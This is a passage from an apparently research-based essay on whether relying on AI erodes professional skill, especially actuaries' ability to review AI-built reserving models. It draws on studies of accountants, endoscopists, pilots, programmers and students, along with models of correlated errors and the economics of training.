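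The skill was accounting for fixed assets, such as machinery, vehicles and buildings. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The company's accounts might spread the cost over ten years, at €10,000 a year, while the tax rules allow a deduction of €25,000 in the first year. Someone has to record the €15,000 difference and track it over the years. The country's rules were complicated and changed often, so accountants learned much of this work by doing it.

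In 2008 the firm introduced software that calculated the depreciation, tracked the differences, reflected changes in the law and produced a report that looked like the tax form. One experienced accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The accountants stopped examining the reports before sending them to the tax agency, although they were legally responsible for them. They rarely used a feature that explained the calculations. The firm made one person responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on, but another accountant admitted to often not paying attention during the internal training.

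In 2015 managers replaced the software to get a single system for all accounting. They did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old software, and the new system had no special functions for fixed assets. The person responsible for the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, and one accountant said the team hadn't known that the old software did this or that anyone needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the software company to trace the differences and correct the tax reports.

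The accountants could no longer do the whole process by hand, and some could not explain where the figures in a tax report came from. To relearn it, they studied the old software's manual and the tax rules, worked through examples in workshops and attended compulsory training. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which the software worked so well that neither staff nor managers saw a reason to spend time on training or checks, which made them more dependent on it. Nobody noticed the loss of skill for seven years because the skill wasn't needed. The study suggests three warning signs that a manager could look for earlier: staff stop following what the software is doing, stop keeping up with the rules or stop checking the output.

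The accountants' difficulty looks more like lost skill than reduced effort, because they struggled even when they were trying hard. But nobody had tested them in 2008, so the interviews can't show how much each person forgot. Two of them joined around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points, so part of the problem was skill they had never gained. The case also can't show how common such losses are, since it covers one firm where the problem had already appeared.

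The software followed fixed rules and almost never failed. Current AI assistants make more mistakes, which may keep actuaries more alert. These assistants can also take over more of the thinking, including the choice of method.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most widely reported evidence on AI itself comes from four Polish clinics. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

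Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

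However, AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods:

- Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.
- The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.
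- The rate fell most at the clinics where it had been highest. This could happen by chance if their earlier rates had been unusually good.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. A change in the patients or the workload could have lowered detection rates in that period, both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI partly made up for a real decline in the doctors' performance. If so, earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by using as a baseline doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

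Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the second period without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the effect of time on similar grounds, calling it "unlikely that their skills would change significantly over a short period". Their own explanation is mostly about effort. They suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also raised the possibility of reduced effort. Records of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel could have helped to test this, but the study had none.

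In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when AI takes over one part. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating" and that the field needed rigorous trials.

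Two other studies found no decline. One, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), followed detection at a Japanese centre for three years and analysed 4,712 patients. Only half of the examination rooms had AI, so the doctors kept practising without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had been good at it beforehand. This is encouraging for mixed use, but it provides little evidence about people who use AI all the time.

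A Norwegian trial came closer to testing that by measuring the same doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors in the trial showed no loss of skill either.

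The final figure for the experienced doctors has an uncertainty range of roughly 23% to 31%, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill. AI also did not improve their detection, so they may have had little reason to depend on it. A tool that does most of a person's work could have a larger effect.

These results received less attention than the Polish ones. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, published two weeks after the Norwegian trial, calls the early results "not good" but mentions neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese study. It describes a trial with software engineers, but the trial measured what they learned from a new task, so it is evidence about gaining skill rather than losing it. Together, the colonoscopy studies don't establish that experienced doctors lose skill within months of starting to use AI.

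### What pilots remember and forget

Spotting a polyp is largely a visual skill, while reviewing a reserve depends more on reasoning. Evidence from aviation suggests reasoning may fade sooner than manual skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different automatic systems and graded how well the pilots coped.

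The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, though some were rusty and let the speed drift. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the system that tells pilots how to steer switched off.

The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

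The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. When an altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Similarly, an actuary who notices an odd zero in a column of reserves has to investigate it.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so their study can't show that the weaker skills had faded. Navigation may just be harder than steering. They also found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and suggested that these pilots had lost skill because they hadn't followed what the computer was doing on ordinary flights. But the wandering could also have caused the errors directly, in which case the problem was attention rather than skill.

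A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe, did measure skill at the start. The researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' manual control held up well, but they became much worse at tasks such as recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. However, stopping flying altogether is a bigger change than working alongside an autopilot. The evidence on manual skills is also mixed. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study as evidence that too much automation had weakened those skills.

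If actuaries follow the same pattern, they might soon get used to writing formulas again after a long break but need more regular practice at working out why a result is wrong. That practice should be varied. Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better in the simulator, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar faults. An actuary who always practises on triangles with a missing factor may get better only at finding missing factors.

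### What people report about their own thinking

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed knowledge workers about tasks they had done with generative AI. People more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

This finding fits the research on over-reliance, but it can't show that anyone lost a skill. The survey asked about thinking during tasks done with AI. It didn't test what people could do without AI, and it had no earlier measurement for comparison. Confidence in AI may lead people to think less, but people may also trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought.

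People also judge changes in their own performance poorly. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed, and the accountants didn't notice for years that their knowledge was fading. Scientific American reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey measured only their concern, so some of them may be worried even though their skills haven't declined.

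### Skills that actuaries no longer need

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand in a car, and point out that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time people could spend learning something useful.

Actuaries have been through this before. They once valued lifetime incomes with commutation functions, which are columns of figures that combine death rates and interest. For each age, a column called D held the number of people still alive, multiplied by a factor that converted future money into today's. A second column, N, held the sum of D for that age and all later ages. An actuary could then find the value of £1 a year for life from age 65, starting immediately, with one division:

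value = N₆₅ ÷ D₆₅

Commutation columns saved hours of arithmetic when people worked by hand. Spreadsheets and packaged software can now add up the individual payments directly, so an actuary can do good work without ever using the columns.

A reviewer still needs to know roughly what the answer should be. Suppose a pension fund owes a fixed £10,000 a year to a 65-year-old who is expected to live another 20 years. The payments will add up to about £200,000, but they are worth less today because the fund can earn interest in the meantime. At 4% a year, they are worth about £136,000. If a program values this pension at £240,000, the reviewer should see at once that something is wrong.

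Reviewing an AI-built model is therefore likely to need at least these skills:

- estimating how large a result should be and which way it should move when an assumption changes
- knowing what the calculation has to include, even if nobody mentioned it in the prompt
- following code or formulas well enough to trace a wrong figure to its source
- recognising when a standard method doesn't suit the data

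An actuary who built a model in a spreadsheet still practised most of these skills, because the actuary chose each step and the software did the arithmetic. An AI agent can also choose the steps, so the move from hand calculation to spreadsheets offers only limited reassurance about AI. Packaged software is a closer comparison because it can also hide the method, as the accountants discovered. They remained responsible for reports they no longer understood, so their loss of skill was a problem even while the software worked.

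None of these studies followed actuaries over time, so they can't show whether routine use of AI weakens actuarial judgement. An insurer could start to find out by adapting the Norwegian design. Actuaries would review models containing seeded errors before they start using an agent and again a year or two later, both times without AI. The insurer would then compare their results with those of colleagues who had continued to build models themselves. The test would have to be large, because if reviewers found 60 of 100 errors the first time and 50 of 100 the second, the true change could be anything from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of four.

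## Do trainees who work with AI learn the judgement that review needs?

The experienced actuaries who now review AI-built models once built such models themselves, but trainees who start today may never do so. If an AI assistant does the work that would have taught them a skill, they never gain it. This gap is harder to notice than the loss of a skill, because the trainee has no earlier performance to compare with.

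Actuaries have traditionally trained on the job while taking a series of professional exams, usually over several years. At work they build actuarial models, which a senior colleague checks and sends back with corrections. Trainees learn methods such as the chain ladder for the exams, and learn on the job what to do when a method gives a strange answer.

Aree Bly, a former consulting actuary who now trains professionals, describes the second kind of learning in the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. As an analyst, Bly often ran a macro or database query that crashed or returned nonsense, sometimes because a model that suited one product did not suit the next. After hours of failed fixes, Bly would go back to the question the calculation was meant to answer. Bly thinks that actuaries form their judgement through this frustrating work and that AI is now taking it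 over.

AI assistants can already write code, clean data and draft reports, and Philip Natoli's agent built a reserve study in seconds. Exams taken without AI still test whether trainees know the methods, but there is usually no comparable test of what trainees used to learn on the job.

The old system did not always work well either. In a panel discussion summarised in *Actuarial Mindsets for Leading in the AI Era* (Poon Affat, 2026), one actuary complained that some practising colleagues run data through models without understanding them. Another panellist doubted that entry-level work was "so automatable" yet. Natoli's experience later that year suggests this doubt is already out of date, at least for building a first version of a reserving model.

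### Programmers learning a new tool

The trial closest to learning on the job involved programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then to retrieve records and handle any that were missing.

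Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio, without using AI.

Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the trial, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

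The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which matter most for review because they test whether someone can work out why code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin think the gap was largest there because participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, much as Bly did.

They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
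|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

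The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged 33%. This suggests that people can use an assistant and still learn. But participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or quicker to learn. The groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

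Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. They already knew how to program and were new only to Trio, so an actuarial trainee who is new to both reserving and code might do better or worse. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show how much either group would have remembered a year later. They also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, whereas a trainee who will use a method for years has more reason to understand it.

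The assistant in the trial only answered in a chat. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with an agent, because they wouldn't have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Students with and without AI

A larger experiment in schools shows how much the design of the assistant can matter. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) compared three groups of high-school students in Turkey, nearly a thousand in all, as they practised mathematics. One group used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a tutoring version with instructions to protect learning, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions. The third group had no AI.

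During practice, grades were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, but its students seem to have gained little lasting advantage despite their much higher practice grades.

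A manager who judged trainees by the work they handed in would therefore have ranked the groups wrongly, because the students who used the plain chatbot looked better than those without AI until they had to work alone.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

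These gains are fairly small. The first test had only five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of a question. But the gains show that access to a chatbot doesn't always reduce learning.

The type of task may explain part of the difference. A chatbot can explain the facts about carbon capture, and the student still has to remember them. Students practise mathematics by working out the answers, so a student who gets an answer from a chatbot misses that practice. Looking for a fault in a reserving model is more like doing a mathematics exercise than learning facts.

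How students used the chatbot probably mattered too. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who mainly had AI write for them produced better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later. This comparison is weak because only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, worked this way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes larger trials, with 1,222 participants, in which AI improved people's immediate results but made their later work without it worse. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In both studies, people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected their results.

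The broadest recent summary is *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education. Of the 1,686 papers in the collection, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found only 52 with strong causal evidence. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article on the review, reports that almost all of the promising uses came with caveats.

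The review also found that students often reported a better experience with AI even when they had learned no more, so asking trainees whether an assistant helps them learn is a poor test. It found no evidence yet on whether any gains last for long. A few studies tested students again after three days to a week, but an actuary may first need to review a model alone years after learning how it works.

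The 52 papers are a better guide than many summaries that report more positive results. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education.

### The nearest match to actuarial study

The most encouraging trial also covered the subjects closest to actuarial work. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes. The subjects included probability, regression, forecasting and simulation, with finance among the applications. Lecturers designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to start using them at once or wait a term.

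Many of the tools were tutors or coaches that asked questions. Most lecturers had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Others had AI play a company's managers or customers, so that students had to ask for the information they needed.

Li and colleagues compared how much exam results had changed since earlier years in classes with the AI tools and in classes still waiting for them. For example, if the average rose from 70 to 74 in the first group and from 70 to 71 in the second, the estimated effect would be three marks. The exams did not allow AI, and most were on paper under supervision.

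The tools raised results by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and by 0.32 when each student did. Either gain would move an average student to about the 60th percentile or slightly above. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.51 for the first figure.

The trial tested AI together with a lecturer's redesign of part of a course, so AI may not have caused all of the improvement. Spending the same time writing more practice questions might also have improved results. The trial was also too small to show which of the many tools worked. An insurer can't expect the same gain from buying every trainee a general assistant, but it could have a senior actuary build a tutor around the firm's own reserving exercises.

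None of these trials tested actuarial trainees, and there is little evidence on other junior professionals. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. This may be because the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about a draft. If that also applies to actuaries, trainees would learn less than their managers from reading the same AI-built model.

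### Are there fewer places to learn?

Trainees also need an employer willing to hire them. Natoli told Davis that businesses may need fewer of the junior staff who used to learn on the job. He added that many older insurance staff are retiring, so the industry could run short of both junior and experienced people. This is the opinion of one chief actuary, who gave no hiring figures.

Employers elsewhere have similar worries. Leandro's *Why HR leaders must rethink workforce design in the AI age* describes a survey of 500 senior human resources and business leaders in the UK by the consulting firm Barnett Waddingham. Of these, 66% were worried that new entrants would miss out on foundational experience as AI took over routine work. This is also opinion, it comes from employers in general, and the firm that published it advises companies on their workforces.

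In the survey, 17% of employers said they had made junior roles redundant because of AI, compared with 18% for mid-level and 15% for senior roles. This doesn't show that juniors have suffered most. These are shares of employers, so a firm that cut one job counts as much as a firm that cut a hundred. The figures also leave out firms that stopped hiring graduates but made nobody redundant.

Some actuaries expect the profession to adapt. Members of Poon Affat's panel pointed out that computers eliminated entry-level calculation jobs, yet the profession kept growing because actuaries could do more valuable work. Like the move to spreadsheets, this precedent offers more reassurance about jobs than about skills.

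Neither Davis nor Leandro gives figures for actuarial trainees. A fall in the number of trainees would also be hard to attribute to AI, because employers hire fewer graduates when business is poor or after hiring too many in earlier years. Tracking the number of trainees hired per experienced actuary hired would be a useful first step, since a general downturn should reduce both.

### What the profession proposes

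In the July bulletin, Dave Dillon recommends that trainees do some early exercises without AI, present their results live and answer questions, and learn how to review. Bly recommends that senior actuaries explain each doubt aloud while junior actuaries watch them decide whether to accept a result. Neither cites a trial of these methods with actuaries, and the evidence for them varies.

**Practice with AI off** has the most support. The programmers who worked without AI were better at debugging afterwards, and the Turkish students who practised without it did better on their own than those who practised with the plain chatbot. A trainee might complete several claims triangles in a spreadsheet before reviewing one completed by an AI agent. One member of Poon Affat's panel wanted "the Excel actuary" to come back so that new entrants have time to understand what they are doing.

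The same evidence doesn't support a complete ban. The tutor largely avoided the harm in Turkey, and the lecturers' tools improved exam results. In *AI, Actuaries, and Education*, a paper for Australia's Actuaries Institute, Priest (2025) argues that bans are almost impossible to enforce and leave students unprepared for work. Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs support the point about enforcement. In one run, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway, and in the next, about a quarter did despite stricter warnings.

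Priest compares AI with calculators and spreadsheets, which teachers once feared but learned to use well. He suggests that education concentrate on higher skills, such as evaluating a model, as AI takes over lower ones, such as recalling facts and applying standard methods. But he asks whether people can master the higher skills if they skip the lower ones, and that question matters most for review. The debugging scores suggest that some hands-on practice is necessary, though one 35-minute exercise can't show how much.

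Firms also have to choose the right exercises. Poon Affat's panel recalled that commutation functions stayed in actuarial exams long after they stopped being practical. Calculating development factors by hand a few times teaches a trainee what the program should do, but doing it every quarter for two years probably teaches little more.

No trial here directly tested having trainees defend their results live. The closest support comes from only two programmers, who had AI write the code and then asked questions about it. A live defence can at least show what a trainee understands, which a polished report no longer does.

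A trainee could still use AI to prepare answers to the obvious questions. Bly's version is harder to fake because trainees must also be able to extend the work without AI and apply it in another context. For the invented claims triangle, a senior actuary might ask what happens if payments continue after age 4 and add another 2%. The reserve for 2022 should rise from zero to about £38,000. If this new factor were added at the end of the faulty loop's list, the loop would skip it and still give zero for 2022. A trainee who understands the code should be able to explain why.

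**Training in review.** Telling people to be careful probably isn't enough, since neither instructions nor the short training given to the Boston consultants prevented over-reliance. Practice at finding errors seems more promising, particularly if trainees learn afterwards which ones they missed. One of Poon Affat's panellists remembered a senior colleague who could take any model's output and find where the model broke. Trainees could practise that on models with deliberately planted errors. The Stanford review gives some support for having trainees make their own estimates before consulting AI, since working independently first can temper people's trust in it.

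Bly's idea that trainees can learn by watching is also plausible, but it takes up senior actuaries' time just as AI gives them more work to review.

### A trial an employer could run

An employer could test the first proposal by randomly dividing its new trainees into two groups. One would use AI freely from the first day. The other would build actuarial models without AI for six months before using it freely.

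Before starting, all trainees would review a few small models containing seeded errors, without AI, and explain each problem they found. They would repeat this with new models after six and 18 months. At the later tests they would also review some models with AI, because that is how they will normally work. Markers shouldn't know which group a trainee was in.

The main difficulty is finding enough trainees. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common rule of thumb is:

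people needed in each group = 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

Detecting a difference as large as the one between Shen and Tamkin's groups, 0.74 standard deviations, would require about 30 trainees in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.3, similar to the effect in the university trial, would require about 180. Adjusting for each trainee's starting ability, as measured by the first test, would reduce this to about 90 if scores on the first and later tests have a correlation of 0.7. Few insurers hire that many trainees, so several would have to take part, perhaps through a professional body.

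The employer should check the assistant's logs, since some trainees in the group without AI will probably use it anyway. The employer should also record how much work each group finishes and how many hours senior staff spend correcting that work, because slower work during those six months costs money.

The test at 18 months matters most. Suppose the group that began without AI is ahead after six months. If the other trainees have caught up by 18 months while using AI, the early practice without it only taught the skill sooner. If the gap remains, the firm has good reason to keep that early practice, even if trainees with AI produce more in their first six months.

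## When does a loss of human skill make the final work worse?

Even if people who rely on AI become worse at reviewing its work, the finished work can still improve, as long as the AI's error rate falls fast enough. Suppose 10% of an assistant's outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, leaving errors in 4% of the outputs. If a better assistant halves the error rate to 5%, the finished work gets worse only if reviewers catch fewer than 20% of the errors, because missing 80% of them also leaves errors in 4% of the outputs.

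Rearranging the escaped-error formula gives the break-even point for any error rate:

lowest acceptable catch rate = 1 − (acceptable share of work with an escaped error ÷ error rate)

| Error rate before review | Catch rate needed to keep escaped errors at 4% |
|---|---|
| 4% or less | No review needed |
| 5% | 20% |
| 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% |

These figures are shares of the work, so a firm that also produces more work needs to catch a larger share of its errors to keep the number it misses the same.

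The last row of the table shows the exception. A new regulation might change how insurers value a benefit, or an insurer might launch a product with no claims history. The language model was trained on little material about either, and its error rate rises to 20%. Reviewers who still catch 60% of errors leave errors in 8% of this work, while those who catch 20% leave errors in 16%.

A doubling of the error rate is plausible, since GPT-5.5's error rate on the practical tasks in INS-ActBench was about twice as high for the smaller associations' exams as for North American and UK ones. The weaker reviewers might also catch fewer than 20% of the errors in such work, since they would have little experience of working out calculations from first principles.

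### Why averages hide the problem

In the invented example below, a firm produces 1,000 pieces of work a year, and 50 of them fall under a new regulation. The firm replaces an older assistant and skilled reviewers with a better assistant and less skilled reviewers, who catch 30% of errors.

| | Older assistant, skilled reviewers | Better assistant, weaker reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on 950 ordinary pieces | 10% | 5% |
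| Error rate on 50 pieces under the new regulation | 20% | 20% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Escaped errors in ordinary work | 38 | 33 |
| Escaped errors under the new regulation | 4 | 7 |
| All escaped errors | 42 | 40 |

Errors under the new regulation have risen by 75%, but a manager who sees only the totals would conclude that the change had helped slightly. These errors may be the expensive ones, because a misread regulation can affect every policy of a certain type and there is no comparable figure from last year to check it against. If an ordinary error costs £10,000 and one under the new regulation costs £100,000, the total cost rises from £780,000 to about £1.03 million, even though there are fewer errors.

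The size of an error also matters in ordinary work. A wrong chart label and a missing development factor each count as one error, but the missing factor reduced the reserve by £323,000 in the earlier example. A firm should therefore weight missed errors by their financial effect and measure catch rates separately for unfamiliar work. It may also need to wait for the effects of lost skill to show, because weaker reviewers would look adequate in a year with no new regulations or products.

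### When many insurers make the same mistake

An error is also more damaging if many insurers make it at once. If 20 insurers each have a 5% chance of misreading a new regulation, on average one of them gets it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more get it wrong is about one in 90 million. If all 20 rely on the same assistant's reading, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the average is still one insurer, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 are wrong.

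Such an error would be hard to spot from outside. A regulator comparing insurers' reserves would find no outlier, and an actuary checking a result against competitors' published figures would find that it agrees.

Marc Schmitt of the University of Oxford argues in the March bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute that AI systems can amplify risk even when each one works well by itself, because they learn from overlapping data and respond to the same signals. For instance, trading programs may all sell when prices become volatile, which makes prices even more volatile and causes diversification to fail when investors need it most. Schmitt wants firms to test how their models interact under stress, and he sees human judgement as a stabilising influence because people differ from one another and act more slowly.

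His main example is a feedback loop in financial markets, and the article reports no measurements of insurers. A common source of error could lead twenty insurers to misread a regulation without any feedback loop. Feedback could make pricing errors worse, though. If several insurers set premiums too low because of the same mistake, others might cut theirs to keep their customers.

How much protection would insurers get by using different language models? The evidence suggests that it would be limited:

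- **Forecasts.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they move in lockstep. The usual range for people is 0.1 to 0.3.
- **National law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).
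- **Code.** Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs in which each program came from a different coding agent. In 87 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The forecasting result is the closest to reserving, but it probably overstates the problem. An event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. The range for people comes from an earlier study, so it may not be directly comparable with the new result. In the coding experiment, more than half of the programs had no failures, so many insurers in the same position would have had a correct program.

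Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 language models and found that none of them solved some open-ended mathematics and coding problems. At least one model correctly answered almost every multiple-choice question, perhaps because one of 67 models is likely to guess correctly. The share of problems that every model failed was 2.5 to 8.3 times as high as estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together. An insurance regulator who compared assistants two at a time could therefore badly underestimate the risk of an industry-wide mistake.

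In programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the choice of language model affected the benefit of combining programs much more than the prompting strategy or programming language did. This suggests that insurers' own prompts might do less to make their results differ than using different models would.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with less than 1% if every employer had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so these shared rejections were not necessarily mistakes.

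*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) provides some contrary evidence from four language models' translations of Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts. Of the 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had a major error from only one model, and none had one from all four. But more than half of the translations of those passages were not judged because they had not looked unusual, so the study may have missed some shared errors.

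Insurers shared sources of error long before AI. They use the same textbook methods, software and consulting firms. No published study appears to have measured whether language models make insurers' reserves more alike.

Human reviewers can limit the damage if they work differently from the AI and from each other. If 20 insurers each have an independent reviewer with a 20% chance of finding a mistake, there is a 99% chance that at least one reviewer finds it. But the other insurers benefit only if they are warned. That chance falls sharply if the mistake is hard for everyone to see, or if all the reviewers learned the subject from the same assistant.

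Insurers have a reason to keep some actuarial models that people built without AI. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared programs from 14 language models with programs that people had written years earlier for the same three tasks. They conclude that AI does not remove the problem of shared failures, but that combining programs from different sources can improve reliability, depending on the task and the programming language. Their measure counts a pair as failing only if both programs fail. An actuary whose two models gave different reserves would know that at least one was wrong, but would still need the skill to find out which.

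### Who pays to train an actuary?

Even if human skill remains valuable, employers may not pay to develop it. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent, builds on Gary Becker's observation that firms spend too little on general skills because rivals can hire the people they train. Professional firms got around this problem by having juniors do useful work while they learned. For example, a US law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews.

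An invented example shows what changes when AI does that work. An insurer spends £70,000 a year on a trainee's pay and supervision for three years and gets work worth £60,000 a year, so the training costs it £30,000 overall. The trained actuary has a 50% chance of staying, which would bring the insurer a profit of £100,000. The expected profit of £50,000 is more than the training cost, so the training is worthwhile.

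Now AI can do the same junior work for £5,000 a year. The trainee's work saves the insurer only that amount, so the net cost of training rises to £195,000. The insurer would lose £145,000 on average by hiring the trainee. Yet if the training is worth £300,000 in total to the actuary, the insurer and any later employers, they would be better off as a group if it went ahead. The insurer also saves money from AI immediately, but benefits from a trained actuary only years later, perhaps after the manager who made the decision has left.

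### Garicano and Rayo on apprenticeship

Garicano and Rayo model this argument mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. A junior has no money to pay for training and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so the junior works for less than the work is worth in exchange. The senior passes on knowledge gradually to keep the junior working longer.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes two opposite effects of AI on the bargain between juniors and the seniors who train them. AI raises the floor by doing the simplest tasks almost for free, so a junior has to know more before their work is worth anything. That leaves the senior less knowledge to sell and shortens the training. But AI can also raise the ceiling by making fully trained people more productive, which makes training them more profitable.

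The result depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio:

ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above about 2.718 (the constant e), training is always at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could make the career path unprofitable.

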